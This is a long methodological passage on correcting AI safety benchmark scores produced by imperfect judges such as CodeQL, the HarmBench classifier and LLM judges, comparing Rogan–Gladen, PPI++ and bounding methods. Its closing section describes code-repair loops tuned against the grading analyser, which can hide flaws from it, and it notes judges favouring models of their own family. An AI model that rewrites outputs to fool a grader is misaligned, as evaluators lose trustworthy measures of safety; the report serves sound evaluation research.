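Reweighting has two limits for AI evaluations. The true mix of flaws is unknown, because an oracle that misses a type of flaw also undercounts it. Estimating the mix therefore requires some reference labels from the new outputs. Reweighting also assumes that the detection rate within each category stays the same. This assumption failed in CASE-Bench, where the queries missed many flaws in tasks for which they had caught the original. Finer categories would help only if there were enough labels for each. The MLCommons benchmark reports 11 types of harm and 11 attacks, or 121 combinations,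 so 859 labels would provide about seven per combination.

It is safer to calibrate on a random sample of each system's own output. Fiedler shows that sharing one calibration between two systems can make their comparison less accurate. In the biology test described earlier, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one of the judges put it 11.5 points behind. This judge's *J* was 0.53 on Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.18 on Gemma 3's. Correcting both models with the error rates from Qwen 2.5's answers divides the gap by 0.53, so Gemma 3 appears to be 21.8 points behind. The correction therefore increases the error in the gap from 16.3 points to 26.6.

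Fiedler therefore recommends measuring *J* for each system and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a clear warning against using the same calibration for both systems, but one that includes zero is not enough to justify doing so. In maths, both judges' intervals included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 3 clearly behind, by 8.9 points under one judge and 5.7 under the other.

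Calibrating separately for each model doubles the labelling and can leave a very uncertain result. In biology, using each model's own error rates gave an estimate of −6.6 points, with a 95% interval from −64 to +35. This avoids a confident result in the wrong direction, but the interval is too wide to show which model is better. Dividing by a *J* as low as 0.18 multiplies every sampling error by more than five.

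## How a labelled sample corrects a score

The formula *θ* = (*p* − *f*)/*J* comes from disease screening. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease. To use the formula, researchers estimate *s* and *f* from a *calibration sample*, a set of outputs that have both the oracle's verdict and a human label. Other methods use the same labels differently and usually give a more precise answer.

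### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Statisticians call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Subtracting *f* removes the score a perfectly safe system would get, and dividing by *J* undoes the shrinking the oracle's errors cause.

In Firouzi and Ghafari's check, CodeQL flagged 34% of the vulnerable programs (*s*) and 10.7% of the safe ones (*f*). If it flags 19.8% of one system's programs, the estimated true rate is (19.8 − 10.7)/(34 − 10.7), or 39%. If it flags 15% of another's, the estimate is (15 − 10.7)/(34 − 10.7), or about 18.5%. The second system appears to write 24% fewer vulnerable programs by the raw scores, but 53% fewer after correction.

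With these error rates, any score below 10.7% gives a negative estimate. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that such an impossible result can mean that the error rates do not apply to the new data. It can also arise by chance, since a system that never writes vulnerable code would score slightly below 10.7% about half the time.

### What the correction costs

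Dividing by *J* also magnifies random error. If CodeQL flags 198 of 1,000 programs, the 95% margin of error on its score is about 2.5 points. Dividing by 0.233 increases this to about 11 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 50%. Even if the researchers know *s* and *f* exactly, the thousand CodeQL verdicts give an estimate only about as precise as human labels for 80 programs would.

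In practice they have to estimate both. If the calibration sample has *m*<sub>u</sub> unsafe and *m*<sub>s</sub> safe outputs and the oracle has scored *n* others, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *θ*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*<sub>u</sub> + (1 − *θ*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*<sub>s</sub>] / *J*²

Edwards and colleagues give an example in which the last term dominates. In an East African survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The test had a sensitivity of 94.1% and a false-positive rate of 3.1%, which puts the corrected rate at 2.4%. But the standard error is 3.7 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 10%. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

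The correction adds much more uncertainty for CodeQL. Suppose researchers label a random sample of 200 programs, find that 78 are vulnerable, and run CodeQL on 1,000 others. The margin of error on the corrected rate is about 25 percentage points. If they ignored CodeQL and reported only the rate in the labelled sample, the margin would be about 7 points.

The same problem arises when a developer wants to show that a model is below a safety limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit on the true rate into a limit on the oracle's score, then lowers it to allow for uncertainty in *s* and *f*. If the limit is 25% vulnerable code, CodeQL should flag 16.5% of the programs written by a model exactly at that limit. If *s* and *f* were known exactly, a model tested on 10,000 programs would pass if CodeQL flagged less than 15.9% of them. If *s* and *f* are instead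 estimated from 100 labelled programs, 25 of them vulnerable, the threshold drops to 10.6%. CodeQL flags 10.7% of safe code, so even a model that never wrote a vulnerable program could easily fail. With 100 human labels and no oracle, a model would pass if 17 or fewer of its programs were vulnerable.

Feng and colleagues show that a good enough judge improves on human labels alone. They also find that every practical method falls well short of a test given the exact values of *s* and *f*.

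### Starting from the human labels

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method that makes no assumptions about how the oracle works. The method takes the share of unlabelled outputs that the oracle flags, then adds the amount by which the oracle undercounted in the labelled sample, or subtracts the amount by which it overcounted.

This can be worse than using the human labels alone if the oracle is poor. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore added a weight, *λ*. For a rate of unsafe outputs, their estimate is

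*θ* = *h* + *λ*(*p*<sub>U</sub> − *p*<sub>L</sub>)

where *h* is the share of the labelled sample that people judged unsafe, and *p*<sub>U</sub> and *p*<sub>L</sub> are the shares that the oracle flags among the unlabelled and labelled outputs. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 gives the human labels alone. With *n* unlabelled and *m* labelled outputs, the most precise weight is

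*λ* = [*n*/(*n* + *m*)] × *Jθ*(1 − *θ*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

which falls to zero as *J* does. Apart from the factor *n*/(*n* + *m*), the weight is the unsafe share of the flagged outputs minus the unsafe share of the unflagged ones.

Suppose people label 200 of 1,200 programs and find 82 vulnerable, or 41%. CodeQL flags 50 of the 200 (25%), but only 198 of the other 1,000 (19.8%). In the labelled sample, 34 of the 50 flagged programs are vulnerable (68%), compared with 48 of the 150 unflagged ones (32%). Flagged programs are more often vulnerable and are overrepresented in the sample, so 41% is probably a little high. The two vulnerability rates differ by 0.36, so *λ* is 0.36 × 1,000/1,200, or 0.30. The corrected estimate is 41% + 0.30 × (19.8% − 25%), or 39.4%.

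A poor oracle makes this estimate less precise but does not bias it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds the condition that the predictions must not depend on the labelled data. If researchers rewrite a judge's instructions until the judge agrees with 200 human labels, they need new labels to correct its scores.

### How the methods compare

The table gives the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, for a random sample of 200 labelled outputs and 1,000 unlabelled ones. One column uses CodeQL's error rates, with 39% of programs vulnerable. The other uses the HarmBench classifier's error rates on the answers Gao tested (*s* = 97%, *f* = 16%), with 45% harmful.

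| Method | CodeQL (*J* = 0.23) | HarmBench classifier (*J* = 0.81) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 25 | 6.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 7.8 | 5.3 |
| PPI++ | 6.5 | 4.7 |

With the classifier, PPI++ gives an estimate as precise as one from more than twice as many human labels. With CodeQL, the gain is equivalent to about 15 extra labels, so running the analyser on another thousand programs saves almost no labelling work.

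Chen, Lu and colleagues prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that this order holds generally. In large samples, PPI++ with the best weight is at least as precise as the original method, which is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. In their simulations with a *J* of 0.2, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

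They also tested the methods on real human comparisons between answers from Claude Opus 4 and those from three rival models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges, with a *J* between 0.14 and 0.46, and human labels were used for a random 10% of the comparisons. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen. For some judges and rivals, an interval around the raw score never contained the true win rate.

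The paper's comparison doesn't include an interval from the human labels alone. A standard calculation from the 41 to 49 labels in each test would give a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide, narrower than any of the corrected intervals. In large samples, PPI++ should give intervals no wider than human labels alone, so the difference probably comes from how the paper calculates its intervals. Even so, judges this weak cannot have added much to the human labels.

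*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* favours Rogan–Gladen and calculates when it is better than using human labels alone. If the judge is equally accurate on safe and unsafe outputs, *J* has to be at least 0.71 even in the best case, where half of the outputs are unsafe and the judge has scored an unlimited number. If only 5% are unsafe, *J* has to be at least 0.92. None of the seven judges tested on human preferences between chatbot answers met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

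The paper's main argument for Rogan–Gladen is that it still works when the labelled sample and the new outputs have different true rates. Suppose the labels come from an old model whose code is 39% vulnerable, and CodeQL flags 19.8% of it. A new model's code is 18.5% vulnerable, and CodeQL flags 15%. If CodeQL's detection rate *s* and false-positive rate *f* have not changed, Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 18.5%. The original prediction-powered method adds the old undercount of 19.2 points to the new score and gives 34%. PPI++ gives 37% because it starts from the old model's rate and adjusts it only slightly.

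Rogan–Gladen is therefore the only one of these methods that can reuse labels from another system. It is also the one that depends on *s* and *f* staying the same, and these often change when the code or answers come from a different source. Researchers who trust only a range for each rate can build that range into the estimate, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does with limits on the judge's errors.

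### Dividing the labels between safe and unsafe outputs

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also calculates how to divide a fixed number of labels when the judge is fairly accurate. In this report's terms, the best ratio of unsafe to safe outputs in the calibration sample is roughly

[*p*/(1 − *p*)] × √[(1 − *s*)/*f*]

For a judge that flags 10% of outputs, with an *s* of 90% and an *f* of 2%, the ratio is 0.25, so a sample of 200 should contain about 40 unsafe outputs and 160 safe ones. The safe ones need more labels because *f* applies to about nine-tenths of the judge's outputs, so a small error in *f* has a large effect on the result. The paper suggests labelling ten outputs of each kind first to get rough values for *s* and *f*.

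This advice is hard to follow exactly because researchers do not know which outputs are unsafe until someone has labelled them. They could label extra flagged outputs, many of which will be unsafe, but the raw counts would then overstate both *s* and *f*. If people label only flagged outputs, both rates come out at 100%. Researchers can avoid overstating the rates by weighting each labelled output by the number of outputs it represents.

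### One calibration for two systems

A team that has already labelled one model's outputs may want to reuse the error rates for the next model. Fiedler tested this on the academic questions described earlier. Qwen 2.5 was the existing model, with known answers for a third of the questions (239 in biology), and Gemma 3 was the new model, with no labels.

A shared calibration divides the whole gap between the raw scores by *J*, including any part of it that the judge's unequal errors created. If a subscript 1 marks the labelled system and 2 the new one, the error in the new system's corrected rate is

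[*θ*₂(*s*₂ − *s*₁) + (1 − *θ*₂)(*f*₂ − *f*₁)] / *J*₁

In biology, Mistral Large accepted 69.9% of Gemma 3's answers and 82.6% of Qwen 2.5's, a gap of −12.7 points. The judge's *J* on Qwen 2.5's answers was 0.38, so the corrected gap was about −33 points, but the true gap was +4.8. Mistral Large had wrongly rejected a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers, while the correction used error rates from Qwen 2.5's answers, where the judge hardly ever rejected correct ones. The correction therefore counted those rejections as Gemma 3's mistakes and put its accuracy at 24%, when it was actually 77%.

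The table compares this result with the alternatives, all using Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Labels | Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | None | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | 239, all for Qwen 2.5 | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate | 239 for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate | About 120 for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |
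| PPI++, separate | 239 for each model | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

Only PPI++ gives the right direction with any confidence, and it overstates the lead by about ten points, probably by chance. Mistral Large's *J* on Gemma 3's answers was only 0.09, so PPI++ gave Mistral Large's verdicts very little weight. Its estimate therefore stayed close to Gemma 3's score on the labelled questions, on which Gemma 3 seems to have done unusually well.

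PPI++ did much better in maths, where the judges were more accurate. With either judge, its estimate of the gap was within about one point of the true value of +0.3, and all its intervals contained that value.

PPI++ cannot fix a calibration shared between systems. Fiedler proves that if all the labels come from another system, the estimate is correct on average only if the weight is 1/*J*, and with this weight PPI++ becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

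Fiedler also ran simulations in which one model was five points more accurate than the other. In one set, *J* differed by 0.05 between the models while the judge's overall quality varied. Even at moderate values of *J*, the 95% intervals from a shared Rogan–Gladen correction contained the true gap less than 95% of the time, and coverage was worse at low values. In the other set, *J* was 0.3 on one model and between 0.3 and 0.6 on the other. At the largest difference, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw scores. PPI++ with separate labels stayed reliable in both sets.

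These simulations were easy conditions for the methods, because the judge was equally accurate on right and wrong answers and the labelled sample came from the same source as the test. The biology results show that real data can be harder.

### Checking whether a calibration can be shared

Fiedler recommends checking *J* for each system and the difference in *J* between them. Both checks clearly indicated a problem in biology. Mistral Large's *J* on Gemma 3's answers could have been zero, and the interval for the difference in *J* between the models excluded zero, running from −0.46 to −0.13.

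Passing the checks is weaker evidence, partly because a small sample may not reveal a difference. For Mistral Large in maths, the interval ran from −0.25 to +0.02 even with 430 labelled questions for each model. The checks also assume that the labelled outputs resemble the rest, which the labelled sample cannot confirm.

A judge can also have the same *J* on two systems but different error rates. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two equally vulnerable systems score 46% and 60%, although the judge's *J* is 0.6 on both. Correcting the 60% with the first system's *f* of 16% gives (0.60 − 0.16)/0.6, or 73%. Using the same correction for both systems widens the false gap from 14 points to 23, and comparing *J* would not reveal the problem. Fiedler's reporting checklist includes the sensitivity and specificity behind each *J*, and readers should compare those.

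The checks also cancel much of the labelling saved by sharing a calibration, because they require labels from both systems, and a team with those labels can calibrate each system separately. Fiedler suggests that once a judge has proved stable on a group of models, later evaluations of those models can share a calibration. This would not cover new models or new safety methods, which are what most papers test.

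### Multiplying by precision

Multiplying an attack success rate by the judge's precision, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* does, is only one part of a complete correction. If *a* is the unsafe share of the flagged outputs (the precision) and *b* is the unsafe share of the unflagged ones, the true rate is

*θ* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

Multiplying the flagged rate by precision counts only the correctly flagged cases, *pa*, and omits the cases the analyser missed. For CodeQL, *pa* is 0.198 × 0.67, or 13%, and the missed cases are 0.802 × 0.32, or 26%. The true rate is 39%, so the "corrected" 13% is further from it than the raw 19.8%. Comparisons between two attacks or two models are also unreliable, because the ratio of their corrected rates is right only if the judge misses the same share of harmful answers from both.

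The complete formula needs no more theory than the short one. Chen and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no verdicts, the complete formula is as precise in large samples as PPI++ with the best weight. In the earlier example with 1,200 programs, both give 39.4%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* could not estimate *b*, because people labelled only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged. Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* that doctors, too, usually confirm only positive results, although estimating a test's error rates normally requires checking negative ones as well.

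A small *b* can matter when flags are rare. Suppose a judge flags 5% of answers and 22% of its flags are correct, as StrongREJECT's were across the labelled answers. Correct flags then make up 1.1% of all answers. If 1% of the unflagged answers are harmful, they add another 0.95%, so the true rate is 2.05%, nearly twice the corrected rate of 1.1%. Labelling 300 random unflagged answers and finding none harmful would show that *b* is probably below 1%.

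Multiplying an attack's success rate by the judge's precision can also understate the success of attacks that make many attempts per request. An attack counts as successful on a request if any of its answers is harmful, so several flagged answers are stronger evidence than one. With a precision of 22%, five independent flags would include at least one harmful answer about 70% of the time. The correction works best for an attack with one answer per request and a judge that misses very few harmful answers, such as the HarmBench classifier on Gao's answers.

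### How many labels a comparison needs

The next table shows how many randomly chosen outputs people would have to label from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. It assumes that PPI++ also uses an unlimited number of oracle verdicts and that the error rates match those in the earlier table.

| True fall | Human labels alone | PPI++ with CodeQL | PPI++ with the HarmBench classifier |
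|---|---|---|---|
| 39% to 29% | 350 | 320 | 140 |
| 5% to 3% | 1,500 | 1,470 | 1,250 |

Even a good classifier saves little labelling when unsafe outputs are rare. If 5% of outputs are unsafe and the classifier's false-positive rate *f* is 16%, only about a quarter of the outputs it flags are actually unsafe. For rare harms, a very low *f* is more useful than a slightly higher detection rate.

These numbers again assume independent outputs, so 350 labels for 35 prompts would tell researchers less than 350 labels for 350 prompts.

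### A procedure for comparing two systems

A paper that compares a safety method with a baseline could use its labels as follows:

1. **Fix the oracle first.** Settle its version, settings and instructions before anyone labels the sample, and keep the labelled outputs out of any later tuning.
2. **Draw labels from both systems.** Choose prompts at random and label both systems' outputs for each one. Comparing answers to the same prompt removes some of the random variation.
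3. **Include unflagged outputs.** A simple random sample does this automatically. If flags are rare, add extra flagged outputs and weight them accordingly.
4. **Blind the labellers.** Remove the system's name and the oracle's verdict, and shuffle the outputs. Style may still give a system away, so it helps to ask labellers afterwards which system they thought they were grading.
5. **Report *s*, *f* and *J* for each system, with intervals.** Publishing the four counts behind them (flagged and unflagged, safe and unsafe) lets readers repeat the correction with another method.
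6. **Correct each system with its own labels.** Use PPI++ or the formula with *a* and *b*, and give the human labels' own result next to it. To get an interval for the difference, resample whole prompts so that paired outputs stay together.
7. **Weaken the claim if the checks fail.** Fiedler warns against switching to whichever estimator gives the most favourable answer. If *J* is close to zero for either system, the paper should rely on the human labels, and if their interval includes zero, it has not shown an improvement.

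## What can be concluded when error rates are known only as ranges

Most papers on AI safety methods have no human labels for their own outputs. Published error rates for the oracle come from other code or other answers and vary between studies, so it is safer to treat them as ranges.

Suppose that CodeQL flags 20% of a model's programs before a safety method is applied and 15% after. From published checks, a reader concludes that CodeQL's sensitivity *s* is between 34% and 60% and its false-positive rate *f* is between 5% and 13%. Economists call this *partial identification*, because the data and assumptions rule out some answers but leave more than one possible. *Partial identification of probability distributions with misclassified data* (Molinari, 2008) develops a general approach for data with classification errors.

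In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) applied the idea early in the pandemic, when few people had been tested and nobody knew how many infections the tests missed. They argued that a range based on believable assumptions is more informative than a single figure based on poorly justified ones. Their range for New York in early April 2020 was 0.8% to 64.5% of the population.

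### Bounds on the true change

The Rogan–Gladen formula gives each system's true rate as (*p* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). Raising either *s* or *f* lowers the result here, so the extremes come from setting both to their highest or both to their lowest values:

| | Flagged | Lowest true rate (*s* = 60%, *f* = 13%) | Highest true rate (*s* = 34%, *f* = 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 20% | 15% | 52% |
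| New system | 15% | 4% | 34% |

If CodeQL has the same error rates on both systems, the true fall is the reported fall of 5 points divided by *J*. The ranges put *J* between 0.21 and 0.55, so the true fall is between 9 and 24 points. The relative reduction is 5/(20 − *f*), with *f* in percentage points, which gives 33% to 71%. Sensitivity cancels out, so estimating the relative reduction requires a range only for *f*.

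If the error rates can differ between the systems, the true rate could have risen by as much as 20 points, with the old system at its lowest possible rate and the new one at its highest. It could also have fallen by as much as 47 points, with the old system at its highest and the new one at its lowest. Any conclusion about whether the rate rose or fell therefore depends on assuming that the error rates are the same for both systems.

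These bounds ignore sampling error. With 1,000 independent programs from each system, the 95% interval for the reported fall runs from 1.7 to 8.3 points. If the analyser's error rates are the same for both systems, the true fall could then be anywhere from 3 to 40 points. For a single rate, *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) gives a more careful way to combine sampling error with uncertainty about a test's accuracy.

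If nothing limits how unequal the errors are, even a large reported gain may not be real. Imai and Yamamoto (2010) prove a related result in *Causal Inference with Differential Measurement Error* for studies that misclassify who received a treatment. When the errors can depend on the outcome, the bounds on the treatment's effect always include zero unless researchers add further assumptions. Ranges for *s* and *f* are assumptions of this kind, and they can be enough when the reported gain is large. In the example, CodeQL's score would have to fall from 20% to below about 9% to show an improvement without assuming equal errors.

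### Which ranges to use

Precision and the share of passed programs that are vulnerable are poor choices for a borrowed range, because assuming a range for either one already assumes something about the true rate. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, makes this objection to Manski and Molinari, who assumed that 60% to 90% of negative test results were correct. Under that assumption, at least 10% of the people tested would be infected even if every test came back negative.

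The same thing happens with code. In Firouzi and Ghafari's check, 32% of the programs that CodeQL passed were vulnerable. A reader who applied that figure to the new system would estimate that at least 27% of its programs were vulnerable, no matter how secure its code was.

Stoye assumed that tests caught 70% to 95% of infections. The resulting bounds were still wide, but they showed that the infection fatality rate in Italy was well above that of flu by mid-April 2020. The method allows the share caught to differ between populations within that range, just as an analyser's error rates may differ between two AI systems.

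The data can also contradict a range. As with the MLCommons judges, *f* cannot exceed the share flagged unless *J* is negative. The *f* of 27% that *A.S.E 2.0* measured on generated programs is therefore too high for a system with a score of 15%.

### Strictness and accuracy

The ranges so far allow any combination of *s* and *f*. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) calculates bounds only from pairs of error rates that can occur together, which can narrow the bounds. How much this helps with a comparison depends on how the two rates vary.

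Suppose CodeQL's accuracy varies with the code, so that *s* rises steadily from 34% to 60% as *f* falls from 13% to 5%. The old system's true rate is then between 27% and 33%, and the new system's is between 10% and 18%. The true rate must have fallen by at least 9 points, even if CodeQL is most accurate on one system's code and least accurate on the other's.

Now suppose CodeQL is stricter on some code, so that *s* and *f* rise together, *s* from 34% to 60% and *f* from 5% to 13%. This brings back the full range, from a rise of 20 points to a fall of 47. In this example, a difference in strictness, unlike one in accuracy, can reverse the result. To defend its comparison, a paper should explain why the oracle would be equally strict on both systems' outputs.

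*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) treats an LLM judge as valid only for a particular comparison, defined by the outcome, the two prompts, the target population and the sampling plan.

A judge's errors may well differ between systems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had language models judge other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Each judge tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider or family, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

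### The break-even check

A reader can also ask how unequal the errors would have to be to produce the reported gain with no real improvement. If *f* and the true rate *θ* stay the same, the score falls by *θ* times the drop in sensitivity, so the drop needed to explain the whole gain is

Δ*p*/*θ*

where Δ*p* is the reported fall. The answer depends on where CodeQL started:

| *s* on the old system | *f* on both | True rate on both | Drop in *s* needed | *s* on the new system |
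|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 27% | 18 points | 42% |
| 60% | 13% | 15% | 34 points | 26% |
| 34% | 5% | 52% | 10 points | 24% |
| 34% | 13% | 33% | 15 points | 19% |

Only the first row stays within the assumed range for *s*. Within these ranges, a drop in sensitivity can explain the whole gain only if *f* is below about 10.5%. A reader who trusts the ranges and has good evidence that *f* is above that level and the same for both systems can rule this explanation out.

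Drops of this size do occur. In CASE-Bench, sensitivity was 23 points lower on model-written code than on the original flaws, and rewriting harmful answers as stories lowered the HarmBench classifier's sensitivity by 24 points. Both comparisons are between kinds of code or text, not between the same model with and without a safety method. The difference in sensitivity may be smaller when only the prompt changes, but papers rarely measure it.

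In the first row, a change in the false-positive rate *f* needs to be only about a third as large as a change in *s* to have the same effect. With *s* fixed, the required drop in *f* is Δ*p*/(1 − *θ*), or 6 to 7.5 points if *f* starts at 13%. In Fiedler's biology test, Mistral Large's false-positive rates on the two models differed by 24 points.

*Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (VanderWeele and Li, 2018) gives a version of the check that requires no values for *s*, *f* or *θ*. CodeQL's score fell by a quarter. If nothing really improved, then *s* or *f* must also have fallen by at least a quarter. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, since a fall of exactly a quarter in *s* alone would explain the whole apparent improvement only if there were no false alarms.

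The same theorem can give a minimum improvement. If a reader is confident that neither *s* nor *f* fell by more than a tenth, and *J* is positive, the new true rate of vulnerable code is at most 0.75/0.9, or 0.83, times the old one, a fall of at least 17%. This requires an assumption only about how much the error rates changed, which may be easier to defend than an assumption about their exact values.

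### When a paper gives only agreement

Some papers report how often the oracle agrees with people but not *s* or *f*. If an oracle is wrong on a share *e* of outputs, the true rate is within *e* of the score, because at worst all its mistakes go in the same direction. With 90% agreement on each system, scores of 20% and 15% are consistent with any change in the true rate from a rise of 15 percentage points to a fall of 25. Agreement would have to be above 97.5% on both systems to guarantee that the true rate fell.

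In *Regression Coefficient Identification Decay in The Presence of Infrequent Classification Errors*, Kreider (2010) found a similar problem in regression analysis, where even rare errors in a yes-or-no explanatory variable can leave the result highly uncertain if nothing is known about where the errors fall.

### Tests for imperfect judges

Ranges can also show whether a system meets a safety limit, such as a maximum of 25% vulnerable code. A model exactly at that limit would get a score between 12% and 25% from CodeQL, depending on *s* and *f*. A score below 12% would therefore show that the model is under the limit, apart from sampling error. With a score of 15% or 20%, the model could be under or over the limit.

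Feng and colleagues designed their significance test to answer the same question, but they estimate *s* and *f* from human labels. They suggest adding known ranges to make those estimates less variable, which would let more good models pass. If a range is wrong, though, the test could pass too many unsafe ones.

Applying the test separately to an old and a new system would show whether each is below the limit, but not whether the new one is better.

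*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends correcting a judge's score only if the calibration sample covers the agent being tested and the judge's verdicts carry some information. Otherwise, it recommends reporting the set of possible values, and a set of possible ranks instead of a single order. The protocol also includes human checks on a random sample. The paper reports no tests of the protocol on real evaluations with live judges.

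### Labels that narrow the bounds

Running more tools cannot reliably replace labels, for the same reason latent-class models can fail. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) instead gets its bounds from outside checks that establish a minimum sensitivity and specificity.

Labelling the flagged outputs usually takes the least work. Suppose each system in the example wrote 1,000 programs, and reviewers read every flagged program, 200 from the old system and 150 from the new one. They confirm that 120 of the old system's programs and 90 of the new system's are vulnerable. At least 12% of the old system's programs and at least 9% of the new system's are therefore vulnerable, however many vulnerable programs CodeQL missed.

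These labels also give a weak upper limit on the true rate of vulnerable programs. If flagged programs are at least as likely to be vulnerable as unflagged ones, the true rate cannot be higher than the precision, which is 60% for both systems here. Manski and Molinari used the same reasoning when they assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people.

A random sample of unflagged outputs gives a much better ceiling. Suppose that reviewers read a random 100 of the new system's 850 unflagged programs and find none vulnerable. They can then say with 95% confidence that no more than about 3% of the unflagged programs are vulnerable. If 3% were, a sample of 100 would contain none only about 5% of the time (0.97 to the power of 100).

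The new system's true rate is then at most 9% plus 3% of the remaining 85%, or 11.6%. This is below the old system's floor of 12%, so the new system's batch is safer. This conclusion requires no assumption about CodeQL's error rates. To show an improvement this way, researchers need a high floor for the old system and a low ceiling for the new one, so they should take the unflagged sample from the new system first.

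An analyser that misses 40% to 66% of vulnerable programs is unlikely to produce such a clean sample. If reviewers found 11 vulnerable programs in the 100, the share of vulnerable programs among those not flagged could be as high as about 18%. The new system's ceiling would then rise to 24%, which is well below the 34% from the ranges alone but too high to show an improvement. The researchers would also need to sample the old system's unflagged programs to raise its floor, and they would probably need several hundred labels from each system.

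The same sample can test the published ranges, which imply that at least 7% of the old system's unflagged programs are vulnerable. If that were true, finding no vulnerable programs among 100 unflagged ones would be very unlikely, so that result would suggest that the ranges do not apply to this code.

### Flipping labels at random

Some researchers test their conclusions by adding errors to the oracle's verdicts. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 37 models gave unsafe answers to attacks written for ten countries, such as a request for help with a Korean housing-deposit fraud. The main judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with human annotators on 82.9% of 700 answers.

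To see whether the judge's mistakes could change the findings, Choi and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations that flipped labels at random, at rates based on how often the judge and the annotators disagreed. They also tried higher error rates. The models' ranking hardly changed, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.933 to 0.975 between the original and simulated rankings (1 means the same order). Choi and colleagues say this result does not rule out systematic bias.

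A stable ranking is what one would expect from the arithmetic. If every label has the same chance *e* of being flipped, a score of *p* becomes, on average,

*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

As long as *e* is below 50%, this brings the scores closer together but keeps them in the same order. Only chance can change the ranking, and it has little effect when each model has hundreds or thousands of answers. The simulation therefore mainly tests whether random noise could reverse the order of models with similar scores.

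In the CodeQL example, flipping 10% of all 2,000 labels at random changes about 200 of them. The average scores become 26% for the old system and 22% for the new one, and the old system comes out safer in fewer than one run in 500. But if the only errors are 51 vulnerable programs from the new system that CodeQL failed to flag, which is 6% of that system's unflagged programs, the new system's score rises from 15% to 20.1% and the old system comes out safer, at 20%.

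A more demanding simulation would give each system its own *s* and *f* and include cases where the judge is stricter on one system than on the other. Researchers could also report how many labels would have to be wrong on one system alone to remove the gain. Here that number is 50. Imai and Yamamoto recommend a similar calculation, which finds the highest level of misclassification at which a conclusion would still hold.

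Choi and colleagues report GPT-5.2's agreement with human annotators only for all models combined, so their data do not show whether it is equally strict with each one. If it disagreed with annotators on 17.1% of every model's answers, the worst-case bounds would overlap for any two models with attack success rates less than 34 points apart. It would then be impossible to rank GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, from these bounds, since their rates were 47.1% and 43.4%.

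The paper also compares three judges on 500 of the answers and takes their agreement as a sign that the findings do not depend on the judge. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5 agreed with each other much more (kappa 0.84) than either did with the annotators (0.59 and 0.69). The two judges may therefore share mistakes, or a standard that differs from the annotators', and replacing one with the other would not reveal either problem.

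## When a method is tuned against the tool that grades it

Some methods for writing safer code use a static analyser as a guide. *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?* (2023) introduced one such method, FDSP, which uses the analyser Bandit. Bandit scans a program, the model proposes fixes for whatever Bandit reports, and the process repeats until Bandit raises no alerts or the attempts run out. If researchers then count Bandit's alerts to evaluate the method, they will find very few, whether or not the code became safer.

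A method that rewrites code until the analyser passes it makes the analyser's error rates differ between the original and rewritten code. If 390 of 1,000 programs are vulnerable, then at the error rates from Firouzi and Ghafari's check, CodeQL flags 133 of those and 65 safe ones. A loop then rewrites all 198 flagged programs until CodeQL passes them, so the number flagged falls by 100%. If every rewrite of a vulnerable program is a real repair, 257 vulnerable programs remain, a fall of 34%. If the rewrites only put the flaws into a form that CodeQL does not recognise, all 390 remain.

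CodeQL passes every vulnerable program that remains, so its sensitivity on the finished programs is zero. Correcting the new score with the old error rates gives a true rate of −46%, which is impossible.

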